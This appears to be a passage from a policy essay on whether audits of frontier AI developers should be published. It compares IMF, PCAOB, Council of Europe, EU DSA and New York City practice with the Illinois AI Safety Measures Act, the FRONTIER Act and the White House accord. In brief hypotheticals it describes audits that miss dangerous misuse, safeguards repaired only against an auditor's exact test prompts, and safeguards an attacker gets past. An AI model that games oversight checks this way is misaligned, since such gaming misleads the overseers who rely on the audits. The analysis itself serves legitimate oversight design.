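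Euro-area banks had to consider investors as well as the coming law. Some bank bonds stop paying interest if the bank's capital falls too low, and the Pillar 2 requirement helps set that threshold. Investors who didn't know the requirement couldn't work out how close a bank was to missing a payment.

The IMF's managing director generally won't recommend a loan unless the borrower agrees to publish the report that supports it. The IMF published 99% of its reports on lending in 2014–22, compared with 94% of Article IV reports. However, it had already published 96% of lending reports in 2009–12, before it extended this condition to all its loans. Most borrowers apparently had their own reasons to publish, perhaps to show private investors that the IMF supported their plans.

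We learn more about the veto from the governments that refused publication than from those that agreed to it. Of the 1,628 country reports that the IMF's Board discussed in 2014–22, 65 stayed unpublished. Five countries (Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei, Oman and Turkmenistan) accounted for about 42% of those 65. Leaving aside Antigua and Barbuda, the other four export oil or gas and didn't borrow from the IMF during that period, so it had little to threaten them with.

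These governments usually weren't protecting sensitive information that the IMF had refused to delete. In 52% of the unpublished cases the IMF recorded no request for changes, and in another 26% it had granted every request. IMF staff concluded that neither sensitive market information nor early disclosure of policy was a major reason for withholding reports. Governments used the veto even though the deletion rules had already dealt with the problems that are supposed to justify it.

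For AI developers, the publication rate would matter less than which companies withheld their audits. Only a few companies train the most capable models. If all but one published, the rate would be high, but the missing audit might concern the most dangerous model. The company withholding it might also be too rich to need outside investors and too far ahead to worry about losing customers, much as an oil exporter can do without the IMF's loans. It could also hope that readers won't assume the worst, as can a restaurant in England that chooses not to display its hygiene rating.

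### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2026 six American technology companies accepted outside audits without promising to publish the results. President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th. The one-page accord sets out four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

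1. Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
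4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors should receive reports from the staff who operate the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor therefore reviews the developer's internal controls to determine whether they are "operating as intended". A developer could pass with a monitoring system that reliably catches the few kinds of misuse it was designed to catch but misses a more dangerous kind.

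The accord requires no reporting beyond the board committee. The National Law Review confirms that companies don't have to publish the audits, and notes that the public may have to rely on what the companies say about them. The accord doesn't forbid publication either, so each company can decide for itself, and the report stays private if the company does nothing. At the IMF, the default is publication. A contract can also give the company this choice, as with the approval right that Anthropic keeps over its first tier of outside evaluators.

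The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the wording from the perspective of someone who worked at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments and negotiates binding conditions with companies. It objects that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, two words a government lawyer would have removed because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the text also says the companies "are committed to doing this". Officials have since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor, though a company that misses it will face embarrassment at most.

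Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the National Law Review identifies the same omissions. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and important findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to understand, but she doesn't call for companies to publish them.

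A more serious weakness is that nobody outside the company has to read the report. The IMF's Executive Board reads every Article IV report, including those that the public never sees. ICAO's member governments could read one another's audits before the public could, and the ECB sets the capital requirements itself. In all three cases, consent affected only whether information already known to outsiders reached the general public. Under the accord, the only guaranteed readers are directors of the company, who may be independent of its managers but still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

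Defenders of the accord can answer that it is only a first stage. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could use those meetings to set a date for publishing summaries and to name any company that refuses.

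ICAO's history is encouraging on this point, but it also suggests that getting consent can be slow. Nine years passed between its first compulsory audits and its deadline for consent, and most countries' aviation authorities changed little in that time. AI developers release new models every few months, so if one took nine years to agree to publication, it would be publishing audits of systems that nobody had described when the audits began.

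The accord also has less reach than ICAO, which could pressure nearly every government. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The public can see who didn't sign, but it may not find out if one of the six signatories receives a bad audit.

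## The case for publishing only what is not fixed

A government can block publication of an IMF report whether or not it follows the IMF's advice. Under conditional publication, findings stay confidential only if the audited party fixes the problems found and cooperates. American law has applied this rule since 2002 to the accounting firms that audit listed companies.

### How the United States inspects its auditors

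After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every year, its inspectors visit the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. They visit most others at least once every three years. They review parts of selected audits, then examine how the firm trains and supervises its accountants and keeps them independent of clients.

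The inspectors' report has two parts. Part I describes faults in particular audits, such as accountants accepting a company's valuation of its property without testing the assumptions behind it. The PCAOB publishes Part I when it issues the report, without naming the client. Part II criticises the firm's quality control system, for instance because its training never explains how to test such assumptions. Under the law on inspections (15 USC 7214), the PCAOB can't publish these criticisms if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report.

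The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out what happens after the firm receives Part II.

1. The firm has 12 months to show what it has done about each criticism. Inspectors expect the firms they visit every year to share a preliminary plan within 60 days.
2. The inspectors evaluate the firm's efforts and make a recommendation to the board.
3. The board decides on each criticism separately.
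4. If the board rules against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, which takes place in private.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. Those that the firm has addressed stay secret.

A firm can satisfy the board without completely fixing the fault. It must act in good faith, choose suitable remedies and make "reasonable progress" on them. The inspectors ask whether the firm has made a real change, whether the change is relevant and well designed, whether it was in operation by the deadline, and whether it works or probably will. A strong effort can earn a favourable decision even if a later inspection finds the same kind of fault. The inspectors are stricter about recurring criticisms, for which more training may not be enough.

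### Deloitte and the releases that followed

The PCAOB had been inspecting the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) for years before it first released criticisms of one of them, in October 2011. According to Compliance Week, inspectors had found the faults at Deloitte in 2007, and the PCAOB had left them out of the report it published in 2008. Deloitte's 12 months to fix them ended in 2009, more than two years before the PCAOB made them public.

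According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms*, PCAOB inspectors found too many cases in which Deloitte's accountants relied on the views of a client's own managers to support significant parts of an audit. PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that the inspectors suspected the problem at Deloitte came partly from a culture that tolerated it.

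The release described Deloitte as it had been four years earlier. The PCAOB cautioned in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that publication reflects only what a firm did during the 12 months it had to fix the faults. Readers in 2011 couldn't tell from the release whether Deloitte had fixed them in 2010.

The PCAOB later released criticisms of EY and KPMG too. EY didn't ask the SEC to review the decision, but it persuaded the PCAOB to attach a statement from the firm, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*. The PCAOB added that it wasn't endorsing the statement. Like the IMF, the PCAOB let the criticized party reply but not edit the findings.

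By 2025 such releases had become almost routine. In February the PCAOB released criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from its 2021 inspections, the fourth time in a row for both firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* (2025). In March it released criticisms of EY from its 2020 inspections, the third time in a row for that firm, according to Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (2025).

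These repeated releases suggest that the largest firms can tolerate the embarrassment, although the PCAOB also demands more each time a criticism returns, so a firm could improve and still fail. Only a few accounting firms are big enough to audit a multinational company, so the company gains little by switching if the PCAOB has criticised most of them. Frontier AI has a similarly small number of suppliers, so customers might not punish a developer much for an unfixed fault if its competitors had unfixed faults as well.

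In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include this provision. In May 2026 the PCAOB still described inspecting firms as part of its work.

### What a release costs an audit firm

Publication seems to hurt audit firms financially. Johnson (2015), in *Does the PCAOB Inspection have an Effect on Audit Fees*, found that firms charged lower fees after the PCAOB released its Part II criticisms of them, while the quality of their audits rose. Supporters of conditional publication would hope for this result, but inspectors had been pressing the same firms to improve before the release, so publicity may not be the only cause.

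Some small firms respond to published criticisms by leaving the business. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examines 158 released reports from 2004 to 2012, covering firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. It links the number of published criticisms to firms' decisions to give up their PCAOB registration, without which they can't audit listed companies. If the weakest firms leave, the average audit gets better even if no firm has improved. The study compares longer lists of published criticisms with shorter ones, so it can't show how many of these firms would have left if the criticisms had stayed secret.

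Publishing deficiencies can also lead to lawsuits. *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2020) describes research by Lundstrom, which found that inspection reports listing audit deficiencies led to more lawsuits against the auditor. After a client goes bankrupt, for instance, lawyers can use the report as a sign that the auditor had broken the rules before. The auditor can't avoid this risk by fixing a deficiency in Part I, because the PCAOB has already published it. But if a firm fixes a Part II criticism in time, the criticism stays unpublished and those lawyers can't use it.

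Long delays weaken the signal. *No news is bad news*, a study of annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015, found that Part II releases came one to four years later than expected. A client that saw no release after 12 months couldn't tell whether its auditor had fixed the faults or the PCAOB was still deciding. The client could ask its auditor for Part II, which firms are free to share, but the auditor could refuse.

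### The anti-torture committee

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also uses publication as a penalty, but mainly for refusing to cooperate. Its European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) inspects prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places of detention. The treaty that created it, in the *European Treaty Series* (1987), obliges governments to admit the committee to any place where a public authority holds people. Inspectors can interview prisoners in private and read their medical files.

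The anti-torture committee (CPT) sends its report to the government, which can keep it confidential or agree to publication. If the government "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation", the committee can issue a public statement after hearing the government's side, according to the CPT's *Public statements*. Such a statement is optional and needs the agreement of two-thirds of the committee's members, whereas the PCAOB has to publish a criticism once the firm has failed to address it and any SEC review is over.

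The CPT rarely issues a public statement. It has issued at least 12 since 1992, including five about Russia, two each about Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each about Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan. By 4 November 2026 it had made 569 visits, and 518 of its reports were public, according to the CPT's *Preventing torture in Europe*. Most of the published reports are therefore public more because states consented than because of this penalty. The CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) explains that twenty countries have agreed in advance to publish every future report, including the United Kingdom and Latvia, which joined in early 2026. Bulgaria is also among them, despite having been the subject of two public statements.

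The committee can publish its findings when a government fails to act on them, as it did with Azerbaijan. It had heard allegations of severe ill-treatment and even torture by police, but the government took no action and didn't answer the committee's letters. In July 2024 the committee issued a public statement and attached its previously unpublished report on a 2022 visit, according to the Council of Europe's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan*. Inspectors returned in September 2025, and the two sides held talks in April 2026. Cooperation had continued, but the talks still dealt with long-standing recommendations that the committee wanted Azerbaijan to carry out, according to the CPT's *News 2026* (2026).

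The approach failed more clearly with Russia. At the end of 2025, 46 of the committee's reports were unpublished, and half of them were about Russia, which had agreed to publish only four. Russia then withdrew from the treaty, effective 1 November 2026. By then the committee had issued five public statements, and the Council of Europe had no stronger penalty to use. An AI developer can't withdraw from a law so easily, but it can decline to renew a voluntary audit contract if the audit embarrasses it.

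### Why the deadline matters

If the law requires every audit report to be published on a set date, a developer gets bad publicity for its faults whether or not it fixes them. If every report stays secret, it can delay repairs without the public noticing. Publishing only unfixed faults rewards a developer for quick repairs and lets the public learn about the faults it has neglected.

Publishing only unfixed problems could also keep much of the candour that confidentiality encourages, since an engineer who points out a weak safeguard gives the company a chance to fix it before the public hears about it.

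The drawback is that outsiders don't learn about faults the company corrected, however serious. A developer that had a dangerous weakness every year and always repaired it just before the deadline would have the same clean public record as one that had none. Publishing the number and general type of corrected faults would help outsiders tell the two apart. Developers would still have a reason to fix faults, because only uncorrected ones would be described in detail.

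### Deciding whether a fault is fixed

Whoever decides that a fault is fixed also decides whether the public hears about it. The PCAOB's board doesn't publish its reasons for that decision, so outsiders can't check whether it was too lenient. *No news is bad news* describes a change from a "soft synergistic" approach to a more antagonistic one around the time of a disciplinary case against Deloitte in 2007. An unfixed fault that became public after the change might have stayed secret before it.

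Letting the auditor decide whether a fault has been fixed would create a conflict of interest if the developer pays her. An unfavourable opinion could put the developer in the news, and she could lose next year's contract. A supervisor such as CAISI would be a better judge if it had enough specialists, and it could publish a yearly count of the faults it had accepted as fixed.

Some repairs are also harder to check than others. If the auditor finds that 300 employees can use an untested model when only 20 should, anyone with access to the permissions can confirm the repair. If she finds that a model sometimes helps with a dangerous request, the developer may train it to refuse only the exact wording she used, so she would have to test the model again with requests the developer hadn't seen. The PCAOB's "reasonable progress" standard is too low for this kind of fault, because a partly repaired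 safeguard can still let an attacker through.

### Harm before the deadline

Suppose a developer has 12 months to repair a safeguard, and after five months someone gets past it and steals hospital records. The developer hasn't missed its deadline, so the auditor's warning would stay secret. The hospital might not find out that the developer had known about the weakness for five months, a fact that could matter in court.

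The PCAOB's rule makes no exception for such cases. The board can't disclose quality-control criticisms for at least 12 months after the report (PCAOB, 2024). An AI law could instead end confidentiality when a serious incident involves a fault the auditor has already identified. It could also let a supervisor restrict the model during the repair period. Without that power, customers and the public would bear a risk they didn't know about so that the developer could avoid embarrassment.

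Conditional publication becomes dangerous when the repair period ends, because it discloses the faults that attackers can still use. It also keeps repaired faults secret, although they are usually the safest to describe. Disclosing unrepaired faults is less dangerous in accounting, because a fraudster gains little from knowing that an audit firm's training is poor. For an AI developer, the published account should identify the safeguard and how long it has been inadequate, but leave out how to defeat it.

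### How long should a developer have?

Twelve months is a reasonable time for an accounting firm to retrain thousands of people, but AI developers release new models every few months. A developer with a year to fix a model could replace it after six months and call the problem solved, even if the new model had the same weakness.

PCAOB inspectors look at the underlying fault rather than its label. If a firm fails to test the assumptions behind an estimate one year and those behind a company takeover the next, they will probably count the second failure as a repeat of the first. An AI law could likewise count the same fault in a new model as a repeat, so that releasing the model didn't give the developer another 12 months to fix it.

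Computer security researchers use much shorter periods. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already using it. Even if the maker fixes the flaw on time, the team still publishes the details, usually after giving users 30 days to install the repair.

A single deadline wouldn't suit every finding in an AI audit. A developer can remove an employee's access in an afternoon, but may need months to hire and train a team that can test for biological risks. The auditor could propose a deadline for each fault and the supervisor could approve it, with a legal maximum to prevent endless extensions. The supervisor would also need a deadline for publishing the faults that aren't fixed. Deloitte had 12 months to fix its faults, but the PCAOB then took more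 than two years to publish them, and an AI developer might have replaced several models in that time.

### No AI law has this rule yet

No frontier AI law or bill appears to make publication depend on whether a developer has fixed a fault. The Great American AI Act draft comes closest, because it requires the auditor to give an opinion on the developer's response to the findings. The draft keeps the audit report confidential whatever that opinion is, but an unfavourable opinion could instead set a deadline for publication.

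The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their audit results whether or not they had fixed the faults. The White House accord doesn't require anyone to tell the public about unfixed faults.

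## The case for a public version required by law

Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish their audit reports, regardless of whether the auditor finds faults or the developer fixes them. Developers may remove some passages first. The rule comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over the act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and it will probably cover both companies.

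### What the Illinois auditor checks

The thresholds for an audit are 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Reorganising the company won't help a developer stay below them, because the developer must count the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and must include its affiliates' revenue.

A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Most of the Act takes effect a year earlier. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives AI safety specialists roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029.

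The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to safety incidents. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

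The Act doesn't say how safe a framework has to be. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. An auditor may think this threshold is far too high, but her job is to check whether the developer kept its promise. The developer could also weaken its framework shortly before an audit. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

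The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the audits as "assessing compliance with the law", which is slightly too broad. The audits don't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state or the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Act. A developer could therefore punish a whistleblower and still receive a clean report.

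The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who doesn't need a state licence but must be competent and have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything she reasonably needs, but it can make her read documents on its premises and restrict her notes.

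The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. Finally, she must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and sign the report. These last requirements help outsiders judge the auditor, and the redacted assessments of Facebook's privacy programme gave readers much less information for doing so.

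### What the public sees

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy on its website with a high-level summary of the findings. The developer writes the summary itself, but another clause forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, but readers will struggle to tell whether it was the real one because they can't see the missing passage.

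### Can Illinois demand the full report?

The Act's text is clear about which version the state receives, although law firms' summaries differ. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general. Both can ask for the auditor's report, but the Act gives them access only "with redactions", which are allowed on the same grounds as in the public version. Illinois therefore has no right under the Act to demand the full report.

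The legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes, because it exempted any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek one in a lawsuit. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Employees who manage the risk of safety incidents can also tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law.

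This arrangement is hard to defend. A developer may withhold a passage from the state's emergency planners because it would endanger public safety, even though the danger comes from publishing the passage, not from letting officials read it. The redactions also make the Act harder to enforce. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and must decide whether a redaction was excessive without seeing the redacted text. A developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

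### Earlier attempts in California and New York

Legislators elsewhere had already tried to require audits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo annual audits, publish redacted reports, and give the attorney general access to the unredacted versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A July 2025 version of SB 53, the California law now in force, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York legislators also removed an annual audit requirement from the RAISE Act. Advocates had pushed for audits in both states, according to MultiState.

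Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditing but didn't require frontier developers to undergo it. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and would have let the public report misconduct. Readers of a published audit could have checked whether the auditor was enrolled, but the bill didn't require developers to have audits or publish them.

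In November 2026, Newsom's expert group went further and recommended mandatory testing that would give California officials unredacted findings, which Illinois officials can't demand.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the U.S. House of Representatives is considering, contains two kinds of audit. The first is an annual compliance audit, in wording that largely matches the Illinois Act. The second applies only to the biggest developers. A federally licensed auditor would judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee both.

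| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licensed auditor is available |
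| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Question for the auditor | Did the developer comply with Section 10 and its own framework? | Did the developer comply with its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
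| Full report | No right for the state to demand it | Under Secretary receives it if the developer redacts the public copy | Auditor sends it to the Under Secretary; the US attorney general can request it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill is unclear about who gets the full compliance audit. One clause, like the Illinois Act, gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general a redacted copy. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version of any document they redact. Read together, they give the Under Secretary both versions and the attorney general only the redacted one.

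The rules for licensed assessments are clearer. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the full text. The permitted reasons for redaction include personal privacy and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", neither of which Illinois lists. The second could cover a great deal, since the auditor's job is to assess safeguards.

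Federal auditors would also get better access. Illinois promises "materials", while the bill adds systems and personnel, the access that Chiodo considers most important.

Publication would be especially useful for the licensed assessments because they require so much judgement. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful auditors could disagree about that, and published reports would let readers see how each had weighed the benefits against the risk. Publication would also put some pressure on the auditors, whom the bill, like the earlier draft, protects from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

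But the public would miss some of the most important updates. The bill keeps the draft's seven-day deadline for an auditor to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the publication rule covers only regular assessment reports. The developer could therefore leave the old report on its website without mentioning that the auditor had changed her mind. It also would not have to publish her opinion on whether its promised repairs were adequate.

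The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, and it went to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a possible floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision Trahan outlined in November would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

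Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and may want stricter rules. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is already drafting his own "AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. A company can support compulsory audits without supporting publication. The White House accord, which OpenAI signed two weeks later, includes audits but not publication.

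Congress could also change what Illinois residents can read about audits. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revision would preserve state laws that give more protection. The Illinois Act lets developers follow a federal law instead if that law meets several conditions, including audit requirements at least roughly as strict as its own, but none of the conditions specifically mentions publishing the audit.

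### The strongest case for compulsory publication

The Illinois Act concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The people at risk may not be customers or investors, but they can vote, campaign for stricter rules or object to a new data centre. To do any of this sensibly, they need to know whether developers are keeping their promises. Published reports also let them see when a weakness keeps reappearing and ask why the attorney general has not acted on it.

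A legal duty to publish also covers developers that would otherwise withhold their audit reports, as a few oil and gas exporters withhold their IMF reports, and it makes public the faults that a developer has repaired, which conditional publication would hide.

Publication also lets other specialists check the auditor's work. They might notice that she read the developer's policies but interviewed nobody, or that she took the developer's word that a safeguard worked. They could compare her report with another auditor's report on a competitor and ask why only one auditor had tested the safeguards. A supervisor could make the same comparisons, but the FTC's supervision of Facebook shows that a supervisor with few staff may not.

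This argument depends on somebody reading the reports and being able to act on them, which is its weakest point. Two existing laws that require companies to publish audits, one European and one from New York City, give some idea of how often that happens.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each service must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service has met its DSA duties, including assessing and reducing risks to society such as illegal content and harm to children. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the service has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

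The platform itself redacts the report, and can remove confidential information and anything that could make its service less secure, undermine public security or harm its users. But it has to send the complete report to the European Commission and a national regulator, along with its reasons for the removals. The EU therefore avoids the main weakness of the Illinois Act.

Publication is slow. A platform has up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish it. The first group of platforms came under these rules in late August 2023, and most published their first audits 15 months later, at the end of November 2024, along with their first risk assessments, which they had carried out in 2023. In that time a frontier developer might have replaced its model more than once. Illinois's 30-day limit would shorten only the final stage, because the period under audit and the audit itself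 took up most of the 15 months.

The first reports disappointed many who studied them. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025), criticised auditors for relying too much on the platforms' own benchmarks, and for giving no conclusion on some duties because the Commission was already investigating them. Readers therefore learned least about the subjects that most worried the regulator. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups examined the risk assessments and complained that platforms had said too little about risks from the design of their services, such as recommendation systems, and had given too little data to show whether their safeguards worked.

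The overall verdicts aren't very informative either. Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall result as one that fails ten important ones. A reader has to go through hundreds of pages to tell the two platforms apart. A summary of a frontier AI audit would have the same problem if it gave only a pass or a fail.

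The Commission also did not need published audits to act. In July 2024, four months before most of the first reports appeared, it told the social network X that it had provisionally found violations involving X's verification badges, advertising archive and data access for researchers. It fined X €120 million in December 2025.

Defenders of compulsory publication can reply that Holznagel could criticise the auditors only because he could read their reports. Outsiders found these weaknesses within months of the first publication, much sooner than Gray could criticise the assessments of Facebook. Publication gave the Commission and the auditors specific criticisms to answer, but one round of reports can't show whether their answers will be any good.

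### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is a more discouraging example. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to get an independent bias audit each year and post a summary of the results online. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't forbid employers to use software with a lower ratio.

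Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audits from only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and found only 13 employers that had posted the notices that should tell applicants about the software.

The students couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its software does. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it. The researchers call the absence of a report "null compliance" because it isn't evidence of a violation.

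Nearly all of the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have changed how they used it, or decided that the law didn't cover them. A duty to publish that companies can avoid in this way works much like a system where audits are published only with the company's consent, because the public sees mostly good results and can't tell what is missing.

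The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. Its staff checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants usually can't tell that software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

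### Would frontier AI audits work better?

Defenders can reply that Local Law 144 failed mainly because outsiders couldn't tell who was supposed to publish. Identifying those companies should be much easier in frontier AI, where few meet the thresholds. From January 2027, large frontier developers will have to file a statement with Illinois to develop or operate their models there, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, a journalist could check the list against the developers' websites in an afternoon. Companies don't always disclose how much computing they use, so a developer might still claim that it hadn't used enough to qualify, but a company selling one of the world's leading models would find it hard to maintain that claim.

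The state should also have more enforcement money per developer than the city's agency had per employer, because the Act makes covered developers pay the cost of administering it. Few job applicants will study an impact ratio, but academics, journalists and rival companies will read an audit of OpenAI or Google closely and explain it to the public.

These replies are convincing about whether the reports will appear, but less so about whether they will be any good. The DSA already has stricter rules on auditors' independence than Illinois does. A platform can't hire an auditor that has sold it related services in the previous year, or keep the same one for more than ten years, yet the first DSA auditors still disappointed their readers. In Illinois, a developer that worries about bad publicity can look for a lenient auditor, and no licensing body exists to stop it. Readers may notice if the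 auditor's methods are weak, but they can't make the developer choose someone better. The FRONTIER Act would deal with this more directly by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or broke the rules.

Illinois could fix its other main weakness without making more information public. If the legislature removed the references to redactions from the clause on the state's access, the attorney general could compare the full report with the published one and challenge a developer that had hidden too much.

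## The case for letting the auditor decide

In Illinois the auditor will write the report, but the developer will choose what to remove from it, write the public summary and post both online. Supporters of auditor control would let the auditor decide the conclusions and when the public can read them, because the auditor has no model to sell.

No American law on frontier AI gives auditors this power. Some evaluators have part of it under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026. The law did not require the companies to make these agreements and does not require them to make new ones, but the terms are specific enough for a legislature to copy.

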